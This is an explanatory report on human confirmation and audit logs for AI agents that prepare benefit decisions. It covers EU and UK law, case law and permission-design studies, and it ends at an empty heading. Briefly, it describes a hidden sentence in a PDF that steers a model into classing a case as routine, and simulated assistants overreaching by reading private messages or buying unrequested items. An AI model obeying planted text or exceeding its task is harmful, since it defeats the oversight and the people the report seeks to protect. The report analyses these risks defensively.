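# Human confirmation and traceable records for AI agents that prepare decisions

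## How an agent prepares a decision and what the human adds

A decision-preparing agent is an AI system that gathers and extracts information over several steps and recommends a decision or action for a person to confirm. Public bodies and companies are building such systems for casework such as benefit claims, permits, court filings and job applications. A person, called the reviewer, accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation. The reviewer's recorded decision is called the confirmation, and the recommended action does not go ahead without it. The reviewer works from a case file, which holds the facts the agent extracted, their sources, any open questions and the recommendation.

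Engineers and lawyers usually call this arrangement "human in the loop". *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) defines it as embedding human oversight directly into AI decision-making, and argues that such set-ups involve many technical design choices and often fail for reasons outside the human's control. Putting a person at the end of the process therefore does little to guarantee effective oversight. Much depends on what information that person receives and what records the organisation keeps afterwards.

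For example, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) describes a prototype for the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. The court's staff receive as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgment in debt cases, meaning judgment against a defendant who has not answered the claim. Its research attorneys have about four minutes for each request. The prototype reads the filings, about 55 pages of PDF per case, and checks them against seven legal requirements, such as whether the debt buyer sued within four years of the last payment. For each requirement, it makes a recommendation and highlights the supporting quote or table in the original PDF, but staff attorneys and judges make the decision.

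### Chatbots, scoring rules and agents that act alone

According to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), there is no consensus on what defines an AI agent. But agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence, over multiple steps, towards a goal that a user has set.

A chatbot doesn't need most of this, because it only answers a question and leaves the rest to the person who asked. MeriTalk's *SSA AI Chief* describes one that the US Social Security Administration runs for its own staff. Employees ask about policy in ordinary language and get an answer with a link to the policy document. They still have to open the claim, find the relevant facts and work out how the policy applies to them. An agent that prepares decisions starts from the claim and does that work.

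A fixed scoring rule adds up points from fields that somebody has already filled in. The same inputs always give the same score, so an office that saves the inputs and the formula can recompute it on paper years later. An agent run twice on the same documents may take a different path the second time, so the office has to save what the agent did the first time. Brian Peltier, the Social Security Administration's chief AI officer, calls agentic AI "nondeterministic" and warns that it can do things one may not expect. IMDA notes, however, that most agents in companies combine deterministic rules with some autonomy. For example, a language model might read a payslip, and ordinary code might then compare the income with a limit.

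Some systems in welfare offices do much less than prepare a decision. The UK Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that only selects Universal Credit claims for staff to examine and decide (IBTimes UK, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*). Michigan's unemployment agency, by contrast, automated the whole process, with no human involved. Its system, MIDAS, flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often nobody monitored, charged the people it had flagged and, if no answer came, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023, *Humans in the Loop*). The system was prone to error, and after a class action the state committed to involving a person in every fraud determination.

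*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user. It treats autonomy as a choice separate from capability, so a very capable agent may still have to ask before every step. The paper distinguishes five roles for the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, and a reviewer is an approver. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts the scale to regulated work. Its example for the approver level is an agent that prepares a complete case file and waits for sign-off before it writes to the record.

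### One case, from document to stored record

This report uses an invented benefits office, with invented figures, as its running example. The office receives 10,000 applications a month. One applicant, a warehouse worker, wants help with his rent and uploads a form, a tenancy agreement and his March payslip.

The office stores the files exactly as it received them, because every later step depends on them, and the agent sorts them by type. ExecutiveBiz's *Nava Labs Releases Open-Source AI Toolkit to Support Public Benefits Caseworkers* describes a toolkit with a tool that already identifies document types, captures the required information and flags issues.

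Next the agent fills in 20 fields, including household size, rent and monthly income. For the income of 2,150 euros, it notes the file, page and line the figure came from and the step that read it. This note is the figure's provenance, which means the recorded origin of a fact, file or action and the steps that produced it. Legal citations do the same job, and Worledge and colleagues had them in mind when they tied each recommendation to specific lines in the filings.

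The next step is to apply the rules. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) describes one way to do this with three cooperating agents. The first draws up a checklist of requirements from the guides that adjudicators use, the second compares each item with the facts of the case, and the third recommends either proceeding or abstaining. It recommends abstaining if a critical gap remains, meaning a missing fact that statute or case law requires or that would determine the outcome. If the warehouse worker had forgotten his payslip, an agent of this kind would leave his income as an open question instead of guessing.

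With the payslip available, the agent compares 2,150 euros with an income limit of 1,900 euros and recommends refusal. The recommendation is wrong because the March pay includes 400 euros of back pay, and the office's rules count only regular income, which is 1,750 euros. The agent read the payslip and compared the two figures correctly, but it should have subtracted the back pay first.

The reviewer has six minutes to check the refusal, which looks sound from the summary alone. If she opens the payslip, she can see the line for back pay, correct the income and turn the refusal into an award.

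Nothing happens to the applicant until she confirms the decision. Then a letter goes out and, if she has caught the mistake, a payment starts. Developers can enforce that order in more than one way. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes an actor that can only analyse and recommend from one that may carry out the action itself once a human has approved it. An agent that can only recommend needs no access to the payment system, because another program pays when the confirmation arrives. Safin and Balta describe a related method called write staging, in which the agent writes to a provisional record that becomes authoritative only when someone promotes it. If the draft is wrong, the office discards it and the official record stays unchanged.

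By the end, the office's systems have logged 40 events for this one case, such as files received, values extracted, rules checked, the confirmation and the dispatch of the letter. Joined by the case number, these events contain the trace, the record of all steps the agent took on the case. Their order matters as much as their content, because an approval that arrives after a payment cannot have confirmed it. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) gives a worked example in which an auditing agent checks afterwards whether the human approval entered the record before the action ran.

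### The office in numbers

| Per case | Per month |
|---|---|
| 1 application | 10,000 applications |
| 20 extracted fields, each correct 99% of the time | 200,000 fields, about 2,000 of them wrong |
| 1 recommendation, wrong in 5% of cases | 500 wrong recommendations |
| 40 logged events | 400,000 events |
| 6 minutes of review | 1,000 hours |
| 4 euros for the review | 40,000 euros |

If the extraction errors are independent, the chance that all 20 fields of a case are right is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82%. Roughly 1,800 case files a month then contain at least one wrong value. That is far more than the 500 wrong recommendations, because many wrong values, such as a misread telephone number, don't affect the recommendation. A recommendation can also be wrong when every field matches its document, as in the warehouse worker's case. Checking all 20 fields against their sources is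 therefore not enough to check the recommendation.

The table also shows that the work is now mostly review, which takes 1,000 hours. Safin and Balta describe application processing as a chain of intake, verification, analysis, decision and notification, and point out that its weakest step limits the whole chain. A faster agent would not reduce the time spent on review.

If an agent is right 95% of the time, a reviewer handling ten cases an hour meets one wrong recommendation every two hours on average. Someone who accepted every case unread would be right just as often, and might go for weeks without hearing of a mistake. These conditions favor automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when available evidence contradicts it. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, describes it as over-trusting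 an automated system that has performed reliably in the past. Worledge and colleagues consider the bias most damaging when people accept a wrong recommendation on a task they would have got right on their own.

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as a person answers many similar approval requests. It can occur even when the person has no special trust in the machine. A fresh reviewer may approve the rent refusal without checking it properly because the agent is usually right, while a sceptical colleague may do the same because it is her sixtieth case that day.

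### What confirmation is for

Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers who want a human in the loop rarely say what the human should do, so nobody can tell whether the human is doing it. They list nine possible roles, some of which have little to do with good decisions, such as preserving jobs or slowing a process down.

In a benefits office, the human reviewer's simplest role is to catch errors, such as a rent entered as 460 euros when it is 640 in the contract, or a rule applied to the wrong income. The reviewer can also supply context, because a recommendation may follow correctly from the general rule and still not suit the person. If an applicant missed the deadline because he was in hospital, for example, the dates in the file support a refusal, but a reviewer with discretion to accept late applications may decide otherwise. She can also give the applicant reasons, though Crootof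 and colleagues caution that her explanation is little more than a rationalisation after the fact unless she understands the basis of the recommendation.

Confirmation is also supposed to make someone answerable for the decision, and this is where a badly designed step harms the reviewer most. Crootof and colleagues hold that a person might legitimately bear responsibility if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Without those she is what M. C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for an outcome she could not affect. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, arrive at similar conditions from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Overseers need to know enough about what the system can and cannot do, see enough of its actions, have real control over its behaviour, and be able to intervene in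 time. Passi and Singh want builders and deployers to share the burden, which seems right, because the reviewer in the benefits office chose neither the six minutes nor the layout of her screen.

### Why confirmation and the record need each other

A record is useful after the decision. Suppose the reviewer missed the back pay and the refusal went out. To correct it, the office has to find out where the 2,150 euros came from. If the warehouse worker appeals, whoever hears the appeal needs to know which income the office used and why. The engineers will want to search for other payslips with back pay, which they can do only if the traces contain the extracted values and their sources. To establish who was responsible, the office must be able to tell whether the mistake arose in the document, the extraction, the rules or the review. Safin and Balta note that European law requires both traceability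 and human oversight of automated decisions.

A careful judgement is of little use once somebody questions it if no record of it exists. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Sheffield City Council (20 004 908)* describes how the council refused Mrs X a concessionary travel pass in 2020 after approving her in earlier years. The ombudsman asked why the council had approved her before. The council could not retrieve her application from ten years earlier. It could not retrieve her 2019 application either, because it had changed IT systems, and it said the system did not store successful applications. It therefore could not comment on what had changed in her circumstances, and it had no way to find out whether the officials who granted the earlier passes had weighed the evidence well.

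Even a complete log may not show whether a human checked the decision. An entry that reads "confirmed, reviewer 7, 10:42" looks the same whether reviewer 7 compared the payslip with the rules or clicked after three seconds. Crootof and colleagues use the term "stand-in" for a human whose presence merely serves as proof that something has been done, whether or not it has. They suspect that many humans in the loop currently play this role.

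The office can make the entry more informative by logging which source pages the reviewer opened, how long she spent, what she changed and the reason she gave. This makes the system more auditable, meaning that it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to establish what happened, whether it was allowed and who was responsible. But a reviewer can open a payslip without reading it and paste the same reason into every case, so the office also has to test whether its reviewers catch errors it already knows about.

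## What the law asks of reviewers and records

The benefits office is in the European Union, where two laws affect its reviewers and logs. The AI Act governs how organisations build and use certain AI systems, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that a machine makes alone. The AI Act requires a capable reviewer because the office's agent is high-risk, and even a good reviewer does not change that classification. The GDPR restriction, by contrast, does not apply to a case if the reviewer really decides it.

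### When an agent counts as high-risk

The AI Act's duties on oversight and logging apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk, and one entry covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits. An agent that recommends refusing rent assistance fits that description.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classifies a system only by its intended purpose. Human involvement can't change that purpose, so the office can't avoid a high-risk classification by having a human take the decision. A provider may still claim an exemption for a system that, for example, does a narrow procedural task or merely prepares an assessment, but adding a human sign-off is not enough to qualify. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the draft reads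 these exemptions narrowly.

The exemptions also do not apply to any system that profiles people. The GDPR defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate personal aspects, such as someone's economic situation. An agent that reads a person's income and compares it with a limit at least comes close to profiling.

The office also can't avoid the rules by splitting the agent into small components. The European Commission's draft would treat components as one system if together they materially influence an individual decision, and it extends this to agents that work through linked actions. A component can stay outside only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't contribute to the examination of an individual case, such as the draft's example of an application for essential public benefits. A program that only sorts uploads by type might stay outside, but the step that read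 2,150 euros from the payslip would not, because the refusal is based on that figure.

All this comes from draft Commission guidelines. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) report in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the consultation ran until 23 June 2026 and that guidance on how to comply would follow separately. Even the final guidelines would not bind the courts.

### Oversight: Articles 14 and 26

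The Act divides duties between a provider, which develops the system, and a deployer, which uses it. An office that builds and uses its own agent is both.

Under Article 14 of the Act (European Commission online edition), the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output in any case, and to stop the system. A screen that only lets the reviewer press "accept" would therefore breach the article.

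Article 14 also names automation bias. The provider must enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output, particularly when the system makes recommendations for human decisions. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal effect of this provision and criticises how it splits responsibility. The provider must create awareness, but the deployer controls much of what causes the bias, such as caseload and time pressure. The paper also questions whether awareness is the right target, rather than the bias itself. The objection seems fair, since a reviewer who knows about automation bias may still approve cases unread when her caseload is heavy.

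Article 26 partly fills this gap. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". The Act does not define support, but it plausibly includes enough time to open the payslip. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, so the warehouse worker should learn that an agent worked on his claim.

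Neither article sets a minimum review time, a maximum caseload or a required catch rate (the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers change or reject). Article 14 sets a comparably specific rule only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer has recognised automation bias, and even harder to test for either.

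So far, practical guidance concentrates on documentation. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued a guideline on Article 14, based on the text of June 2024. According to an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, an organisation chart does not prove oversight; deployers need to name a reviewer, specify her decision authority, the events that trigger her intervention and an escalation route, and record what happened when the system behaved abnormally. An office could do all of this without knowing how many errors its reviewers miss.

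### Logs: Articles 12, 19 and 26

A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 12 requires the logs to cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider follow the system after release, and helping the deployer monitor it. For most systems, the article does not specify which fields to log or require a record of which documents a reviewer opened.

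Remote biometric identification is again the exception. There the logs must show at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. A lawyer for the benefits office could argue from this that the Act leaves other deployers free to omit the reviewer's name. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues, by contrast, that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls fall short of Article 12, because they miss many serious failures in joint work by humans and AI that come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. This reading of the law is contestable, since the article refers to the functioning of the system. Logging the human side is still sound advice, because the office can't monitor its process if it records only the system's part.

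Article 19 requires the provider, and Article 26 the deployer, to keep the automatic logs under its control. Each must keep them for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. At 400,000 events a month, the benefits office would hold at least 2.4 million events.

The six-month minimum is probably too short for benefits. Sheffield City Council, for example, needed Mrs X's application after a year and could not retrieve it. If applicants can appeal or reapply after a year, a log that the office deletes after six months can hardly be appropriate to its purpose. But the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary.

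### When the AI Act's duties start

These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before that date, on the ground that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

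The benefits office may have even longer to comply. A system already in service when the duties begin falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if nothing has changed. An office that launches its agent in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before it has to comply. Nobody has settled whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change in design, which matters because offices may well replace their models every few months.

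A weaker duty has applied since February 2025, when the Act began requiring providers and deployers to ensure the AI literacy of their staff. The Omnibus softened this duty in July 2026, and they now only have to take measures to support AI literacy.

### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, as refusing a benefit clearly does. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats this right as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person does not invoke it. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards.

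A public office would normally rely on a law. The conditions are stricter if the file contains health data, as it would for an applicant who missed a deadline because he was in hospital. The office then needs safeguards and either explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest.

A reviewer confirms every case, so the word "solely" seems to exempt the office, though the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, makes this less certain. A lender refused a woman, OQ, a loan after it received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection authority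 sided with SCHUFA, and OQ went to court.

The CJEU checked whether there was a decision, whether it rested solely on automated processing and whether it affected OQ significantly. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. SCHUFA had calculated the score automatically. The score affected OQ significantly because the lender "draws strongly" on it, and an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all cases. In those circumstances, the score was itself a decision under Article 22, even though a different company refused the loan.

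The Court ruled as it did mainly because OQ could otherwise be left without an explanation. If the score were only a preparatory act, SCHUFA would owe her none because it had decided nothing, and the bank could give her none because it did not know how the score was produced. As a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses, the outcome depended on the factual finding that low scores nearly always led to refusal. The Court took that finding from the German court and gave no percentage above which reliance becomes strong.

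Unlike SCHUFA, the benefits office both runs the agent and makes the decision. An applicant can ask it for the logic of the recommendation and the reasons for the refusal, so the gap that worried the Court does not arise in the same way. It is therefore an open question whether a recommendation can count as a separate decision inside a single organisation. Even if it cannot, the office's own decision rests solely on automated processing if the confirmation is a formality.

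The judgment's finding concerned low scores that led to refusals, the decisions that harm applicants, so an overall acceptance rate is the wrong figure for the office to watch. Reviewers might correct many awards but almost never reverse a recommended refusal.

Where Article 22 applies, people also have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU held that this information must explain the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. An office without a trace of the case would struggle to give that explanation. The Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, including a new wording of Article 22, but these were still under negotiation when the AI Omnibus passed, according to the law firm White & Case.

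### Four tests of real involvement

The EU data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines on automated decision-making explain how much a human must do before a decision stops being solely automated, which neither the GDPR nor the SCHUFA judgment does. Under the guidelines, oversight has to be more than a "token gesture", and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence on it.

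The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put a test for solely automated decisions into UK statute. It replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it allows the government to make regulations about which kinds of involvement qualify.

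The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, had already described the reviewer's job more fully in its guidance on AI and data protection. Under this guidance, reviewers should weigh and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data and other relevant factors, and have real power to go against the system. The guidance is more demanding than the statute, and a tribunal need not adopt it.

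The British Act is more lenient than EU law in one respect. It generally permits solely automated decisions, provided that the organisation informs people, lets them make representations and contest the result, and offers human intervention on request. Only decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data, remain under tighter limits. If the human review is weak, an office in Britain therefore owes the applicant these safeguards, whereas an office in the EU may have had no right to decide that way.

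California has the most concrete wording. Its privacy agency's rules on automated decision-making technology cover tools that replace or substantially replace human decision-making in significant decisions, in fields such as lending, housing and employment. The rules count a human as involved only if she knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If any of these conditions is not met, the business must give people notice before it uses the tool, access to information about it and, with exceptions, a way to opt out. Businesses that already use such tools must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules apply to companies, so a public benefits office would fall outside them.

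Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI, which IMDA published in January 2026, recommends that organisations define when an agent needs human approval, train the people who approve, and regularly audit whether their oversight works. The audit recommendation goes further than the binding texts. An office could follow it by measuring its reviewers' catch rate.

| Rule | Applies from | What human review requires |
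|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22, read with the 2018 guidelines | 25 May 2018 | Authority and competence to change the decision, and attention to all relevant data |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | 5 February 2026 | Meaningful involvement, judged partly by the extent of profiling |
| California's rules | 1 January 2027 | Ability to interpret the output, analysis of it and of other relevant information, and authority to change the decision |
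| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | 2 December 2027, or by 2 August 2030 for public authorities' existing systems | Competence, training, authority and support, and awareness of automation bias |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Defined approval points, training and regular audits of oversight |

### The reviewer who takes ten seconds

Suppose the office's reviewers accept 99% of recommendations and spend ten seconds on each. They would need about 28 hours a month for all 10,000 cases, instead of the 1,000 hours the office has planned. With 20 fields in a case file, they would have half a second per field.

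The acceptance rate alone doesn't show how well reviewers catch errors. If an agent were right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer would accept 99% of its recommendations. But this agent makes 500 wrong recommendations a month, and the reviewers change or reject only 100 recommendations. Even if all 100 were real errors, 400 wrong decisions would still go out, so the reviewers catch at most 20% of the errors.

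The ten-second review would very probably fail under the 2018 guidelines. The reviewer may have the authority and competence to change the decision, but nobody can consider a form, a tenancy agreement and a payslip in that time. The office would then need a law that authorises automated decisions and provides safeguards. The review would very probably also fail under the British regulator's criteria and, if it applied to the office, California's requirement to analyse the output and other relevant information.

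Some case law supports this. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in deactivating drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, and that Article 22 therefore protected those drivers. A court can thus examine whether the person who signed off on a decision really reviewed it. But a symbolic review is an easy case, and the judgment gives no standard for assessing a reviewer who takes 90 seconds, opens the payslip and overlooks the back pay.

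The AI Act gives a less certain answer. On a narrow reading, the office meets Article 26 if it can show a regulator that its reviewers have training and authority and that the screen has a button for rejection. On a broader reading, reviewers with ten seconds per case lack the necessary support, and the office has failed to monitor a process that lets through at least 400 errors a month. The broader reading better fits the purpose of Article 14, which is to prevent or minimise risks to fundamental rights. No court has chosen between the two readings, and none is likely to before the duties apply. The Omnibus provides for Commission guidelines on these articles, which may narrow the range of possible readings.

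No authority has set a review time or an acceptance rate that determines whether a review is adequate under any of these laws. A fixed time would be a poor test, because a reviewer can leave a case open for six minutes without reading it. It is also unsettled whether an office must measure its catch rate.

### Do these duties legitimise weak review?

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that they do harm. He argues that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it lets governments justify using faulty systems because a human is formally in charge. When something goes wrong, front-line officials get the blame. Green would instead require agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to justify its use and show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

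Article 14 is open to this criticism because it requires awareness and the ability to intervene. An office can document both without finding out whether its reviewers catch errors, so the ten-second office could have a complete compliance file.

But without such duties, affected people would have even less basis for challenging a decision. SCHUFA had told OQ that it made no decisions, and the regulator had rejected her complaint. Article 22 gave her a claim to bring before a court, and the ruling changed the legal position of credit scoring across the EU. Uber's drivers used the same article against Uber, even though the company had humans in its process. The AI Act also requires deployers to inform people about the system, and its Article 86 gives them a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them.

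Both sides have a point, but Green's argument is stronger where the law requires only that a reviewer exist than where a court can examine what the reviewer did. The applicant cannot supply the evidence a court would need, because only the office knows how long its reviewers took and how often they disagreed with the agent. Under the GDPR, however, the office must demonstrate that it handled the applicant's data lawfully. A log that reads "confirmed, reviewer 7, 10:42" would give it very little evidence of this.

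## Choosing which steps a person must confirm

European law calls for a capable person to decide the warehouse worker's claim, but it doesn't specify which of the agent's other steps need that person's approval. The office logs 40 events per case. If reviewers had to approve every event, their 1,000 hours a month would leave nine seconds for each, so the office has to choose which steps they must confirm.

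### Sorting the steps

The office can start by listing everything the agent may do, from sorting uploads to requesting a payment. For each step, it can then ask how much harm a mistake would cause, whether anyone could undo it in time, whether it would affect people outside the office, and how likely the agent is to be wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a similar approach, in which automated policy can handle low-risk, reversible actions and people review those that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence.

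Whether a step can be reversed depends on timing as well as technology. The office can withdraw a refusal with a few clicks, but if it does so three months later, the warehouse worker may already have lost his flat. Effects on other people are easy to miss because they can come from steps that look like fact-finding. An agent that emails an employer to verify a payslip also tells the employer that the employee has applied for benefits.

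The agent's own confidence is a poor measure of uncertainty. It read 2,150 euros correctly from the payslip and had no reason to report low confidence, yet its recommendation was wrong. The office needs warning signs that it can check independently, such as a payslip with more than one type of pay, an income close to the limit or an unfamiliar kind of document. A person should confirm any step that could do serious harm and is hard to undo, however confident the agent is.

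| Step | Possible harm | Can the office undo it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort uploads by type | A file lands in the wrong category | Yes | Runs alone |
| Read income from the payslip | A wrong figure enters the draft | Yes, until the decision | Runs alone, with doubtful readings listed as open questions |
| Ask the applicant for a missing document | He loses time | Mostly | Runs alone, with fixed wording |
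| Contact the employer | The employer learns of the claim | No | Needs confirmation |
| Refuse or award the benefit | The applicant loses rent money, or has to repay it later | Only in part | Needs confirmation |
| Delete an uploaded document | Evidence disappears | No | Forbidden |

The office should agree on this table in writing, because people judge risk differently. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers and label 125 actions of a coding agent. The "pragmatic" reviewer labeled 87 of them safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. Real staff might agree more or less than these simulated reviewers did, but an office that lets each reviewer decide which steps need confirmation will probably treat similar cases differently.

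Some warning signs appear only when a case arrives, so software has to help decide which cases a person must confirm. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guideline from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises against leaving that decision to a language model that reads the same untrusted content as the agent. An applicant could hide a sentence in a PDF that causes the model to class his case as routine. AWS recommends that fixed rules determine the result, with a language model at most making suggestions.

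### Five ways to arrange confirmation

Having a person confirm every action wears reviewers out, even though it looks like the most cautious choice. Turan simulated a reviewer who handles 25 requests perfectly and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When the software sent this reviewer every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the 64% of actions with the highest risk scores, 42% of the dangerous ones did. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. Both shares are high because the software was bad at recognising danger in a deliberately difficult set of actions. Still, confirming everything makes sense mainly for an agent that takes few actions, all of them serious.

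The office could instead have the reviewer confirm a plan before the agent starts. This is useful when it matters which steps the agent takes, for example when it proposes to contact an employer or search another agency's database. But the reviewer approves the plan before anyone knows the facts. In the warehouse worker's case, a reviewer could reasonably approve "read the payslip, compare the income with the limit, draft a decision", and the plan would still lead to the wrong refusal.

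If the reviewer confirms only the final decision, they make one judgement per case and have six minutes to make it. This works if all the agent's earlier work stayed in a draft that the office can discard. If the agent has already written to the employer, the confirmation comes too late to prevent that. The reviewer also has to find any early mistake in a finished case file, where a wrong figure may already have affected the calculation and the draft letter.

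A standing rule sets in advance whether a whole class of actions is allowed, forbidden or sent to a person for confirmation. AWS accepts such rules for routine work but points out that people then exercise their judgement when they grant the permission, rather than when the agent acts. It wants each permission to cover a specific command, resource or form of input, and to be open to audit and revocation. "The agent may send letters" would be far too broad, but "The agent may send the standard request for a missing payslip to the applicant's registered address" would be acceptable.

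The remaining arrangement is automated review, in which a program, often another language model, checks each action and passes some to a person. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. These agents often forced users to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they could barely see or control.

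An automated reviewer can also learn to imitate its user's decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 participants which personal data an assistant could share and trained a model to predict their answers. The model was right 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% when it was most confident. But participants often granted too much or too little access, and a model that imitates their decisions will repeat those mistakes.

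A mixture seems best for the benefits office. Standing rules can cover routine internal steps, and a person should confirm every award or refusal. Automated review can flag cases for closer attention, but it should not issue a refusal by itself, because the office would then be making a solely automated decision.

### Yan's test of user-written rules

Standing rules are attractive because they could settle many decisions at once. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether they do so in practice. In the study, 113 people in the United States who didn't work in the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, travel and banking. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a 25-dollar airport lounge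 pass.

Yan compared three permission designs. One group of 34 participants approved or denied every action. For another 44, a language model had decided beforehand which actions needed approval. The remaining 35 set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. They blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, though the second difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most required actions went ahead under all three designs.

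The rules explain part of this. Participants set 114 of 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and only 10 to "allow", so most decisions came back to them during the day. Of the 245 overreaching actions in this group, 199 triggered a prompt under an "ask" rule, and participants approved 133 of them. Another 15 ran under "allow" rules, so participants personally approved about nine in ten of the overreaching actions that went through.

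| Group | Prompts per person | Approval rate when asked about overreach | Total time, including writing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 10.0 | 46.1% | 120 seconds |
| Wrote rules | 10.9 | 66.8% | 129 seconds |

It is unclear why the rule-writers approved so much. The approval rates are not strictly comparable, because rule-writers saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask". Those who chose "never" for private data, for instance, were not asked about the private messages. But this cannot explain the overall gap, because Yan counted actions as blocked when a "never" rule stopped them, and the rule-writers still blocked less. Perhaps writing rules made participants feel they had already dealt with the risk, though Yan did not collect their reasons.

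Broad categories made firm rules difficult, because "never spend money" would also have blocked the taxi that the task required. For private data, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". Every private-data action in the study was overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing the task required, but participants couldn't know this when they wrote the rule.

The automated group had a different weakness. The language model correctly sent all seven overreaching actions to the participants, but they approved almost half of them. Good sorting doesn't ensure that people recognise the errors they are shown.

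The study is limited because participants spent about 11 minutes on a simulation in which nobody could lose money or privacy. After the initial random assignment, Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group alone, although the result was similar in the original sample. Benefits reviewers are trained staff who follow the office's rules when handling other people's cases, so the percentages don't apply to them. Yan's design lesson probably does apply, which is that an "ask" rule only postpones the decision, even though it looks like a cautious middle option. Before adopting an "ask" rule, the office should estimate how many prompts it will create and whether it has the staff to answer them.

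### From approving to intervening

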